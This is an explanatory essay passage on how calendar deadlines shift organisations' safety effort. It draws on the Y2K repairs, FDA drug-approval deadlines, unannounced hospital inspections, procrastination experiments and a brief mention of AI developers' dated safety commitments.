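# How dated deadlines distort where organisations spend safety effort

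## Deadlines and duties that never end

The Year 2000 problem (Y2K) was a fault in software that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Governments and companies spent years on repairs, nearly all of which had to be ready by midnight on 31 December 1999. After the date passed with only minor disruptions, US federal officials turned to the problem they expected next, the security of government computers. Most of them thought it was a different sort of job. Nextgov's *Lessons learned* reported in January 2000 that the date change had come with a set deadline, while security was "an ongoing challenge without a set deadline". Clay Hollister, chief information officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, called the source and timing of a security threat "vaporous", which he said made it much harder to manage.

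In 2000, US officials repeatedly compared computer security with Y2K. At a March hearing, printed as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Computer Security* (2000), Representative Jim Turner recalled that with Y2K "we had a date certain we were working toward", and that getting past it meant success. John Tritak, who directed the government's Critical Infrastructure Assurance Office, pointed out that security threats could arrive at any time. According to Government Executive's *Wanted* (2000), John Gilligan, the Energy Department's chief information officer, also distinguished making systems compliant, which Y2K work had required, from making them secure.

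The White House budget office wrote that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline and so was "much simpler to address". It was commenting on *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO agreed that Y2K was finite, but thought that many of the methods used to address it, central leadership in particular, would carry over to security.

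A *dated deadline* is a calendar day, set in advance, by which specified work must be done or on which a rule takes effect. A *continuing duty* is safety work that is never finished, such as monitoring, patching (installing software makers' fixes), testing controls or answering requests. An organisation can perform a continuing duty well or badly on any given day.

Gilligan described an example of such neglect to the March hearing. The previous summer, auditors had visited one of the Energy Department's laboratories and found the best firewall in the department and very good security policies. But some of its computers ran software that was years out of date and lacked dozens of patches. Some passwords were easy to guess, and a few were the word "password". Gilligan blamed scattered management and mentioned no deadline. Still, the laboratory had done well at installing a firewall, which is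 a job that can be finished, and badly at keeping every machine up to date, which never ends. Rich Pethia, who ran a computer emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same hearing that organisations often left patches uninstalled because the work was too slow, too complex "or just too low a priority".

### Four kinds of date

Dated deadlines differ in where the date comes from and in how much work remains the morning after.

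The calendar set the Y2K deadline, and no official could postpone it. Twenty years later, John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, still described it as an "immutable deadline" in *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (Government Executive, 2020).

Other dates mark the start of a lasting duty. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a law on how organisations handle personal data, applied from 25 May 2018. Since then, its article on security has required organisations to ensure the "ongoing" confidentiality of their systems and maintain a process for "regularly testing" their protections. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, contrasted GDPR with Y2K and warned that preparation for it "doesn't end on 25 May 2018" (Think Digital Partners, 2018).

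A deadline can also recur every year. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, requires a public company's annual report to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. The company's auditor must attest to that assessment. The assessment describes the controls as of the end of the fiscal year, although they have to work all year.

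Organisations also set dates for themselves. Companies pledge to reach a target by a certain year, often when no law requires it. Governments also do this, as when a presidential directive of May 1998 gave the United States five years to become able to protect its critical infrastructure. That set a 2003 deadline for work that has no natural end.

Real rules mix these forms. GDPR, for example, also requires the European Commission to report on the law by 25 May 2020 and every four years after that. Any deadline can be moved unless outside events fix it. The US securities regulator more than once gave small companies extra time to comply with Section 404, and bills before Congress in 2007 would have required auditors to attest every three years instead of annually. An organisation that expects an extension has less reason to hurry, so a finding about one kind of date can't be assumed to hold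 for another.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that dated deadlines distort safety effort runs together five premises. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Effort gathers before the date. People and money move to the dated task as the day comes near. A record of hours or spending that stayed level from start to finish would count against this. A late rush of completed items would not prove it, because a count of finished systems can jump at the end even when the weekly hours never changed.

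2. The effort comes from undated work. *Displacement* is the loss of other work because people or money moved to the dated task. An organisation that met its date with new staff and new money may have displaced nothing, and neglect that was already there before the date came into view needs another explanation. Federal computer security in 2000 is a useful warning. It was weak, but GAO traced the weakness chiefly to poor management of security programmes, so the weakness alone cannot show that Y2K had taken the staff away.

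3. The effort goes to what someone will check. *Narrowing* is a shift of attention towards the part of a risk that the rule or target names and checks, and Gilligan's distinction between compliant and secure systems points at it. The premise fails if the unchecked parts of the same risk receive as much care as before. As a claim about dates, it also fails if inspection with no deadline attached narrows attention just as much.

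4. Effort falls afterwards. *Decay* is a fall in effort or compliance after the date has passed. GAO officials worried about it almost at once: Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, told Congress four weeks into the new year that organisations must not lose the momentum they had built up. Activity that held steady a year or two later would count against decay. A fall that reflects nothing more than a finished job is no evidence for it either, though "finished" needs care. Many Y2K repairs used "windowing", a way of interpreting two-digit years without expanding the date field, and Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported testimony that this was closer to a patch than a permanent solution.

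5. Missed dates can pass without consequence. *Lapse* is the quiet disappearance of a target whose date arrives without anyone reporting the outcome. A fine would count against this premise, and so would a public admission that the organisation had missed its target, with reasons.

No single date is likely to show every effect on the list. If missing a date has no consequences, an organisation has little reason to concentrate effort before it. A date set by outside events would probably produce a strong rush and no lapse, since anyone can see the failures on the day. A voluntary pledge might well produce a weak rush and then a lapse.

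Several of these effects also have causes unrelated to deadlines. A large job takes staff from other work whether or not it has a due date. Checklists narrow attention whenever inspectors rely on them, and people gradually stop following a rule that nobody enforces. The deadline's effect is only the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the same job, with the same checks and penalties, had no deadline.

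### When moving effort is a distortion

Even if all five premises held for some deadline, it would not follow that anything had gone wrong, because moving people to an urgent task is often right. GAO noted in September 2000 that federal agencies had put off other technology investments during the Y2K repairs, and it called the focus on Y2K "appropriate". Tom Giammo, a former associate director at GAO, looked back on the same years and saw "a total breakdown". In Giammo's view, agencies had acted on emotion and dropped proper risk-management method, which would have saved a good deal of time and money. The two judgements differ over whether the agencies had a better option, not over whether effort moved.

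A *distortion* is a division of effort that is worse for safety than one the organisation could have chosen. The comparison includes only options open to the organisation with the people and money it had or could have obtained, judged on what it knew or could have found out at the time. Without these limits the term would be useless, because there is always a better division in hindsight, so every organisation's choice would count as a distortion.

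Even insiders find the comparison hard to make. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a chapter from a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, quotes technical staff who thought the Air Force had spent far more than necessary and left more useful work undone as a result. Senior leaders had refused to accept any risk, which the chapter treats as reasonable given that the threat might have been highly disruptive. The actual disruption was slight. But since more testing could always reduce the risk a little further, managers had almost no basis for declaring a task complete. The chapter does not settle whether the response was in proportion to the risk, because it is extremely difficult to link particular repairs to the eventual outcome.

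Willemssen reported that a hospital in Sri Lanka had found an ECG (heart) monitoring unit that it could not use because of a Y2K fault. A hypothetical hospital with a similar problem makes a good test of the definition. It learns a month ahead that its heart monitors will fail on a known day. Its ten technicians normally do routine checks of ventilators and other equipment, but the manager stops every check for the month and puts all ten on the monitors.

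Whether the manager's decision is right depends on the alternatives, as some invented figures show. If nobody repairs the monitors and the checks continue, the hospital should expect five serious injuries. If all ten technicians do the repairs, it should expect no serious injuries from the monitors and 0.4 from faults that the missed checks would have caught. The manager's decision is plainly better than leaving the monitors alone, so if those are the only two options, the hospital has displacement without distortion.

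Now suppose that six technicians could finish the repairs in time, leaving four to check the most dangerous equipment, and that expected injuries would then be 0.1. In that case the manager's decision is a distortion, even though it still prevents more than nine-tenths of the harm. It should be judged against the best option the hospital had, because doing nothing is too low a standard.

It also matters when the hospital began choosing between repairs and safety checks. If it had known about the fault for two years and could have repaired the monitors a few at a time, stopping the checks in the last month may be its best remaining option, but the two-year plan is still a distortion. The nature of the fault matters too. Another Sri Lankan hospital found date faults in two blood gas analysers but reported no significant effect on their tests. Stopping safety checks to fix a fault like that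 would be a distortion from the first day, provided the hospital could have found out that the fault was harmless.

In practice the manager has no such figures. Everyone sees a monitor fail on the expected day, but a ventilator fault that a skipped check would have caught may do its harm months later, and the hospital may never connect that harm to the skipped check. Displacement is therefore much easier to document than distortion. Someone who alleges distortion has to name the alternative and give a reason to think it was available and safer.

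Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem of dividing effort. A *frontier AI developer* builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and its *safety framework* is its published policy for testing those models for severe risks and responding to them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses frameworks that twelve developers had published by December 2025. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies under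 California's law design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify what the companies say. Testing and monitoring AI models are continuing duties, but developers have put calendar dates on some of their safety promises.

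## Why effort gathers before a date

Work on a task with a deadline tends to speed up as the deadline approaches, partly because people give more weight to rewards and penalties that are near. It also speeds up because managers and regulators can spot a missed deadline much more easily than a neglected duty that has no deadline.

### Why people start late

The psychologists Steel and König, in *Integrating Theories of Motivation* (2006), combined four older theories of choice into one, which they called temporal motivation theory. Its core is a formula:

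motivation = (expectancy × value) / (1 + impatience × delay)

Expectancy is a person's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the work will succeed. Value is how much the person wants the result, and delay is the time until it arrives. Impatience is how strongly the person discounts future results. The 1 in the denominator keeps motivation from becoming infinite when the delay reaches zero. The full theory also counts gains and losses separately.

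Suppose an engineer has a repair to finish by a certain day, puts the chance of success at 0.8 and values the result at 100. Impatience is 0.1 per day. With 90 days to go, motivation is 80 / (1 + 9), which is 8. With 10 days to go, it is 80 / (1 + 1), which is 40. The repair is as important as before, but the engineer's motivation is five times as strong. Motivation rises by only about 5 points over the first 40 days, but by 40 points over the last 10.

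Other work competes for the engineer's time. If the pull of that work stays at 20, the engineer starts the repair when 30 days remain, because the repair's pull then becomes stronger.

Steel and König illustrate this with three imaginary students who are assigned an essay on 15 September, due on 15 December. Anne begins on 29 November, and Betty and Colin begin on 5 December. Betty starts late because she cares less about grades and doubts her ability. Colin wants a good grade the most, but he is also the most impulsive. The same late start can have different causes, so a remedy that works for Colin may not help Betty.

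The benefit of a continuing duty is usually an accident that does not happen, at a time nobody knows, so the delay in the formula never shrinks. If that is right, motivation to perform the duty stays level while motivation to work on the dated task rises above it as the date approaches. People would then neglect the duty mainly in the last stretch before the date. Earlier on, they would put off the dated task instead.

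It is less clear whether the formula describes teams. Much research on teams has followed a rival model from Connie Gersick, in which a group changes pace suddenly around the midpoint of its project. Steel and König reanalysed published counts of how often team members mentioned time, which they took as a sign of work pace. As they expected, the running total followed a curve rather than a straight line. This is fairly weak evidence about effort, since a team can mention time more often without working longer hours. The curve's better fit also does not rule out a jump at the midpoint.

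### What a nearer date can do

The same formula gives an argument for deadlines. If people neglect distant goals, dividing a long project into parts with earlier deadlines should make them start sooner. Steel and König work through an example of a 90-day project that competes with temptations. The person works on it for 15 days if the only deadline is at the end, and for 30 days if it is divided into three subgoals, each worth 80% as much to them as the whole project. But smaller goals are less satisfying to reach, so at some point dividing the project further reduces motivation.

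In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) paid 60 students to proofread three texts over three weeks. The students earned ten cents for each error they found and were fined a dollar for each day they were late. One group had to return a text every week, another could return all three at the end, and the third chose its own dates. The students with weekly deadlines found the most errors and had the shortest delays. Those with a single final deadline did worst on both measures, and those who set their own dates came in between.

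In a companion study of professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of those who could choose the due dates for three papers committed themselves to dates before the last day, even though this earned them no extra marks and risked a penalty for lateness. Many people evidently know that they put things off and will accept some risk to prevent it. However, these students did not space their dates as well as they could have, and a class with evenly spaced deadlines got better grades.

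These results matter because the deadlines improved the quality of the work as well as its timing. But in the proofreading experiment, the experimenters could count nearly everything they wanted from the students, and they paid for it. They did not record what else the students neglected in order to return a text each week.

More time can also discourage people. *The Mere Deadline Effect* (Zhu et al., 2019) found that a longer deadline leads people to infer that a goal is harder, even when the deadline's length is incidental. A summary of the research in Medical Xpress (2018) adds that people may then procrastinate more and be more likely to quit. An organisation that moves a date back to relieve its staff could therefore lose part of the extra time.

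### Rewarding the work that can be checked

Discounting helps to explain when people turn to a dated task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains which other work people give up to do it. The paper considers an employer who wants several things from one worker and can measure only some of them. One of its examples is about finishing on time.

A homeowner hires a builder and wants careful work as well as a prompt finish. The homeowner can easily measure progress against the schedule, but not care, courtesy or attention to detail.

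1. On a fixed wage, the builder is content to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how the hours are divided. The homeowner asks for 25 hours on careful work and 15 on keeping to the schedule, and the builder agrees.

2. The homeowner now adds a bonus worth £10 for each hour that goes into the schedule. There is no matching bonus for care, because the homeowner cannot measure it.

3. If the builder moves one hour from care to the schedule, the week is no more tiring and pays £10 more. The same is true of the next hour, and of every hour after that.

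4. The builder ends up spending no time on care. Total hours may well go up, since it is worth working past 40 until another hour feels like more than £10 of trouble.

The homeowner gets more effort from the builder but a worse job. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version in which a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, however quickly it is finished. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no reward for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risky pay. Workers' dislike of risky pay had been the usual explanation for why employers offer weak incentives.

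Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include clauses rewarding timely completion, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do include them. On their account, this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a reward for speed does less damage. They acknowledge that the reason may also be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause.

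A dated safety task is like the schedule in this example, because anyone can check whether an organisation met the deadline, and it may face a penalty if it did not. A continuing duty is like the care, at least where nobody measures it well.

The argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours, but some tasks help each other. A list of every machine, drawn up for a dated repair, might make routine patching easier afterwards, in which case rewarding the repair would also help the patching. Complete neglect is also an extreme result, which follows from assuming that the imaginary builder is indifferent between the tasks. A hospital technician may care a good deal about checking ventilators.

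In the model, the worker chooses an amount of effort once. Holmstrom and Milgrom had earlier shown that this is equivalent to working at a steady rate throughout, so the model contains no last-minute rush. A date with a penalty could therefore draw people away from unmeasured work from the first week, even if nobody procrastinated.

One remedy is to measure the neglected work better, and another is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without tempting them to neglect the second worker's tasks.

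### Urgency without a reason

The builder moves hours because of the money, which is a good reason. Choosing the urgent task first is often sensible. The important task may be harder or further from completion, the urgent one may pay sooner and with more certainty, or the person may intend to do both in turn. Zhu et al. (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, asked whether people favour urgent tasks even when they have no such reason.

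In five experiments that controlled for these explanations, people were still more likely to choose a task with a lower payoff when it seemed about to expire, even though the time pressure wasn't real. According to the Press Herald, people who felt busier were more likely to make this choice. Meng Zhu, who led the research, told the newspaper that people preoccupied with urgency can "lose sight of the outcomes".

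The experimental results don't carry over directly to organisations, because the participants chose for themselves between small tasks with small rewards. In a hospital or a software company, a manager usually assigns the work, and different people may do the dated task and the continuing duty. Technicians can keep to a fixed rota for equipment checks even if they all feel pressed by some other date. An organisation can also hire more people to handle the extra work.

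A manager who will take the blame for a missed date has a real reason to favour the dated task, apart from any bias. So when an organisation moves staff to meet a date, a case study usually cannot show whether the cause was a mistaken sense of urgency, the threat of blame, or too much work for the people available.

### Ten people and 26 weeks

The effect of too much work is easy to underestimate, and an example can separate it from the effect of starting late. An organisation has ten staff and 26 weeks to finish a dated project that needs 200 person-weeks (one person-week is one person's work for one week). A continuing duty needs six people every week, or 156 person-weeks over the same period. Together the two jobs need 356 person-weeks, but ten people can supply only 260.

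If the manager spreads the project evenly, it takes between seven and eight people each week. That leaves an average of 2.3 people for a duty that needs six. By the deadline, the duty has received 60 person-weeks of work, 96 fewer than it needs.

If the manager leaves the project until the last 20 weeks, six people do the full duty for the first six weeks while the other four do something else. Then all ten work on the project, and nobody works on the duty for 20 weeks. The duty gets only 36 person-weeks of work, 120 fewer than it needs. After the date, six of the ten go back to the duty and the other four work through the backlog.

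| | Project spread evenly | Project left to the last 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Person-weeks spent on the duty | 60 | 36 |
| Person-weeks short at the date | 96 | 120 |
| Weeks with nobody on the duty | 0 | 20 |
| Weeks for four staff to catch up | 24 | 30 |

Workload accounts for 96 person-weeks of the shortfall, which no timetable can avoid with ten people and 26 weeks if the project is to be ready on time. The other 24 come from delay, because four people who could have worked on the project during the first six weeks did not. Delay therefore accounts for a fifth of the final shortfall, though someone who arrived in week 15 and found the duty abandoned might well blame procrastination for all of it.

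Separating the jobs would mean keeping six people on the duty throughout, which protects it completely. But the remaining four can put only 104 person-weeks into the project by the date, leaving it 96 short. Everyone will notice that shortage, so a manager who expects to be penalised for it has an obvious motive to shift it back to the duty.

Four more staff would cover both jobs with a little to spare. A 50-week deadline would also work, because the four people not needed for the duty could finish the project in that time. Whoever chose 26 weeks therefore also had some influence over the first 96 person-weeks, even if the staff did not.

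The catch-up times assume that people can do the missed work later. Often they can. A patch installed three months late still closes a hole, although the hole was open in the meantime. But nobody can go back and watch for an intruder who came in week 12. For work like this, 20 weeks of no monitoring may be far worse than 26 weeks of reduced monitoring, and comparing 120 with 96 does not capture that difference.

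### Drug approvals before the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a rare case where work can be observed before and after a deadline came into force. Until 1992 it had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA commits to reviewing nine in ten applications by a set date. The limit is six months for priority drugs, which are those expected to improve significantly on existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 after 1997. If the agency misses its targets, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars that pay for staff.

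*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, it estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month. Once the six-month limit was in force, a priority drug's chance of approval was about eight times higher in month six than in month four. By month eight, it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the limit existed, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight. The decline after the deadline was uneven, with approvals still frequent in month seven and picking up again in month nine.

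The other drugs provide a better test because their deadline moved. Under the 12-month limit, approvals peaked in month 12. When the limit changed to 10 months, they peaked in month 10, at nearly twenty times the rate for that month under the old limit. It is hard to see what about the drugs themselves would have shifted the peak by two months at just that time. Even so, the rate in month 10 was only about twice the rate in the two months after it, and that difference could be due to chance.

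Decisions cluster before the deadline, but it is less certain that effort does, because Carpenter and colleagues counted approvals and had no record of the hours reviewers worked. They did adjust for the size of the FDA's drug review staff, which more than doubled between 1981 and 2005.

### Did the hurry make drugs less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) had already argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved close to a deadline more often had serious safety problems after approval, meaning withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the drug's label. Their first figures were 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for the rest.

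The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had missed many others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline and 5% of 226 others, or roughly 13 drugs against 11. The correction cut the difference between the two rates from nearly fivefold to threefold, which shows how much the result depended on a handful of cases.

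Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that deadlines do the most harm to the last stages of a review, when officials settle a drug's label and the plan for managing its risks.

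FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that the 2012 analysis had omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. Using a cleaned data set and further adjustments, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant".

The claim that deadlines let more dangerous drugs through is plausible but still in dispute, because the two groups of drugs may not have been alike to begin with. A review may run to its last weeks because the evidence on a drug is hard to judge, and such a drug might cause problems whenever the FDA approved it. Researchers can adjust for this only as far as they can measure what made the drug difficult. This problem doesn't affect the evidence that deadlines change the timing of approvals, because the peak in approvals moved when the deadline moved.

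We have good reason to expect the problem, whatever its size. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a missed deadline is easy to see and brings a quick, certain penalty, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure, and may take years to appear. This gives the FDA much the same incentive as the builder with a bonus for speed.

### Dates that carry no penalty

Drug regulators also hurry before dates that nobody has imposed on them. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) collected approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of them, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. The surge in the week before Thanksgiving appeared only in the United States, and the one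 before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

A formal target does not seem to explain the December surge in drug approvals. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so a yearly quota should have produced a surge in that month. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators like to finish pending work before a new period starts. December approvals were especially high in years when the regulator had approved few drugs in earlier months.

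The drugs approved before these informal dates had more reports of harm, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was stronger for drugs from the busiest Decembers. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that this was because December drugs were chemically more novel or treated different diseases, or because companies had timed their applications to get an easy review. Reports of harm are an imperfect measure because a popular drug gets more of them, but further checks with US data took account of how widely people used each drug.

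The December rush in drug approvals suggests that a date can affect effort even when no money depends on it. A regulator loses no fees by approving a drug in January instead. The FDA's formal deadlines do have money attached, so the effect of the date can't be separated from the effect of the money. The finding fits the urgency experiments, but researchers inferred the clear-desk explanation from the pattern of approvals, without observing the reviewers at work.

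Even if hurried reviews cause harm, the deadlines may still be worth having. Critics had complained for two decades that the FDA was too slow, and databases of side effects don't record patients who die waiting for a good drug. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of faster decisions could outweigh the harm. Cohen and colleagues make what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited. They add that if regulators are too cautious in general, it makes little sense to relax only for the drugs that happen to come up in December. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from the busiest periods a second review.

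### Hospitals under inspection

Hospital inspections let researchers study scrutiny that comes without a known date. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, sends inspectors for several days without advance notice. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, covering about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks.

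The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for patients admitted during an inspection and 7.21% for other patients. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 800 admissions. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22 points. The death rate fell further in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

The hospitals do not appear to have turned difficult patients away while the inspectors were there. The number of admissions did not change significantly, and the patients had similar characteristics and reasons for admission. What the staff did differently remains unknown. Barnett and colleagues also found no significant change in certain infections, deaths after cardiac arrest or a set of standard safety indicators.

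Other research on accreditation is mostly favourable but harder to interpret. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, counted 15 studies that reported a benefit for patients' clinical outcomes, five that found no benefit, and none that found a negative effect overall. Several of these studies compared hospitals with high and low compliance with accreditation standards. A well-run hospital is likely to do better on both compliance and patient survival, whether or not one causes the other. Barnett and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each hospital with itself a few weeks apart.

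Deaths fell slightly while the inspectors were present, which counts against a simple version of narrowing. If staff had merely turned from patients to whatever they expected the inspectors to check, deaths should have stayed level or risen. Close observation seems to have improved care more generally. Since the hospitals did not know the day in advance, the effect came from the inspectors' presence, not from an approaching deadline. The death rate went back up once the inspectors had gone.

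## Work put off for the Year 2000 repairs

Two-digit years caused trouble when a program did arithmetic with dates. Suppose a benefits program calculates age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In 1999, it calculates the age of a pensioner born in 1930 as 99 − 30, or 69. In 2000, which is stored as 00, it calculates 0 − 30, or −30. The program might then reject the pensioner's claim, or drop the minus sign and treat the pensioner as a 30-year-old.

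The same fault can appear at any turn of a century. In the late 1960s, power engineers in Montevideo, Uruguay, wanted to predict a river's flow from records going back to 1890, but their database had room for only two digits of the year. They got round this with a code in which, for example, 01 stood for 1890. The story comes from the National Research Council's full study of the Air Force's Y2K work, *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (National Academies Press, 2007).

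Y2K is a good place to look for displacement, because no US agency could slow down in the hope of an extension.

### A late start

The government had plenty of notice. A federal standard from 1968 specified two-digit years, and its 1988 replacement strongly recommended four digits for data that agencies exchanged. Yet one official recalled in the National Academies Press volume that only three people were working on the problem at Air Force level in 1995, and that they felt like vacuum cleaner salesmen when they took it to their leaders.

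The National Research Council quotes one explanation, that a chief information officer who expected to stay two to four years had little reason to ask for $40 million and disrupt working systems to prevent a failure that was years away and that many people thought unreal. This fits the formula in which motivation stays low while a result is distant. It also fits self-interest, since the officer would probably have left before the date.

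GAO reported in June 1999 what the 24 largest departments and agencies had spent and expected to spend.

| Fiscal year | Y2K cost |
|---|---|
| 1996 | $72 million |
| 1997 | $830 million |
| 1998 | over $2.7 billion |
| 1999 | about $4 billion |
| 2000 | $981 million (estimate) |

The figure for 1999 is the $8.7 billion total minus the other years and a small sum for later work. Spending follows effort more closely than a count of drug approvals does, so this is fairly good evidence that effort built up before the date. But nine of the agencies had not tracked their actual costs separately, so some of the early figures are estimates. The late peak was also partly due to the order of the work, since agencies had to repair systems before they could test them. An Air Force guide from 1997 cited a forecast that testing would take 40% of the total effort.

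### How the government organised the repairs

From May 1997, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required the main agencies to report their progress every quarter. Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, began publishing grades for them that autumn. The Energy Department later told GAO that highly visible measures such as these report cards caught its senior managers' attention. In February 1998, the President set up a council to lead the effort and told agency heads to give Y2K the highest priority.

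In December 1997, OMB also brought forward the deadline for agencies to put their repaired systems into use, from November 1999 to March 1999. Agencies could miss the new deadline and still have time to finish before 1 January 2000, which nobody could move. In mid-May 1999, with seven months left, ten agencies reported that they had not finished work on their most important systems.

The estimated cost of the Year 2000 repairs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, with $1.2 billion of the increase coming in the last three months. Part of the rise reflects a change in counting. From August 1998, GAO added up the agencies' own submissions, and OMB's total for May 1999 was $688 million lower.

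In October 1998, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, about a third of it for the Defense Department. The government also let agencies rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay and offer bonuses to programmers who might otherwise leave. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some critical systems in time without the emergency money and the freedom to move other resources.

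Extra money and people should reduce displacement, just as four more staff would have covered both jobs in the ten-person example. In several cases the emergency fund also helped to pay for other work. Agencies told GAO that they had used Y2K money to help make up for cuts to their regular budgets, which covered some activities unrelated to Y2K. The fund also paid for new personal computers and network equipment, some of which replaced obsolete machines that were not worth upgrading.

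### What the agencies put off

Even with this help, agencies postponed a good deal of other work. In his June 1999 testimony, David Walker, the head of GAO, gave these examples:

- The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, delayed all or part of seven provisions of the Balanced Budget Act of 1997. They required changes to systems that it was repairing.
- The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave Congress a list of 28 provisions in a tax reform bill that could interfere with its repairs because of the dates on which they took effect. Congress set later dates for 13 of them.
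- The Department of Housing and Urban Development suspended work on integrating three critical systems.
- The State Department stopped all system development unrelated to Y2K in September 1998.
- At least six agencies froze or restricted changes to their software for parts of 1999 and early 2000, or planned to.

Y2K repairs almost certainly displaced other work. The Medicare agency said it had delayed one further project because it would have taken too many resources from Y2K. The Air Force had the same conflict on a smaller scale. Local units often had to pay for repairs themselves, and a manager quoted in the National Academies Press volume said they sometimes saw Y2K as "siphoning off funds".

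It is much less clear that Y2K repairs displaced safety work. Nearly every item on Walker's list is a project that can be finished, and none is a continuing duty that an agency had stopped performing. Several of the projects had their own legal deadlines, but Congress could change those dates and not the Y2K deadline, so the Y2K repairs took priority.

The list of delayed work would probably look the same whether or not agencies kept up their continuing duties. An agency that expects to miss a date set by law has to tell Congress, but one whose staff have stopped reading security logs does not have to tell anyone. GAO said that the total amount of delayed work was unknown and that OMB would have to determine it.

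GAO named computer security among the demands that "have not vanished; in fact, they have grown". But it meant that security would need more resources in future, and it gave no figures for people or money moved away from security. Its evidence of weak security came from audits going back to mid-1996, when agencies had hardly begun to spend on Y2K. In September 2000, GAO reported significant weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies. The Y2K repairs did not create the problem, though they may well have delayed attempts to correct it.

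The software freezes need separate treatment because they had two purposes. In May 1999, OMB told agencies to allow only changes that were absolutely necessary, warning that a change could introduce a new fault into a system that had already passed its Y2K tests and could take resources away from other repairs. Only the second reason involves putting off work to free resources for repairs, since the first would justify a freeze even in an agency with unlimited staff.

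### The freeze at the Air Force

The Air Force froze its software from the second half of 1999 into 2000. Before the freeze, one unit had released new versions of a critical command-and-control system more than once a week. During the freeze, the unit released them less than once every three to four months, according to the National Academies Press volume.

Approval of software changes became very slow. In one extreme case, developers added a carriage return to a single line of a program about 500,000 lines long. They then had to repeat the Y2K tests, obtain an independent check and get approval from a lieutenant general. Another office did not submit its next release because the freeze would end before anyone approved it.

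Managers worried about what would happen after the certification freeze, because delayed changes grow larger, and larger changes are more likely to go wrong when they are all installed around the world. The freeze ended on 15 March 2000, and the group that distributed much of the Air Force's software expected a flood of delayed changes the next day. It later said that this "hasn't been a problem".

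It is unclear why the backlog did so little harm. The longer wait may have allowed better testing, or many of the weekly changes may have been of little use, in which case the freeze delayed little valuable work.

However, the group was talking about the burden on its support staff. The Air Force's normal changes included security patches as well as new features. If a patch was delayed for several months, an intruder could have used the hole in the meantime without adding to the support staff's workload in March.

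### Checking things that hardly mattered

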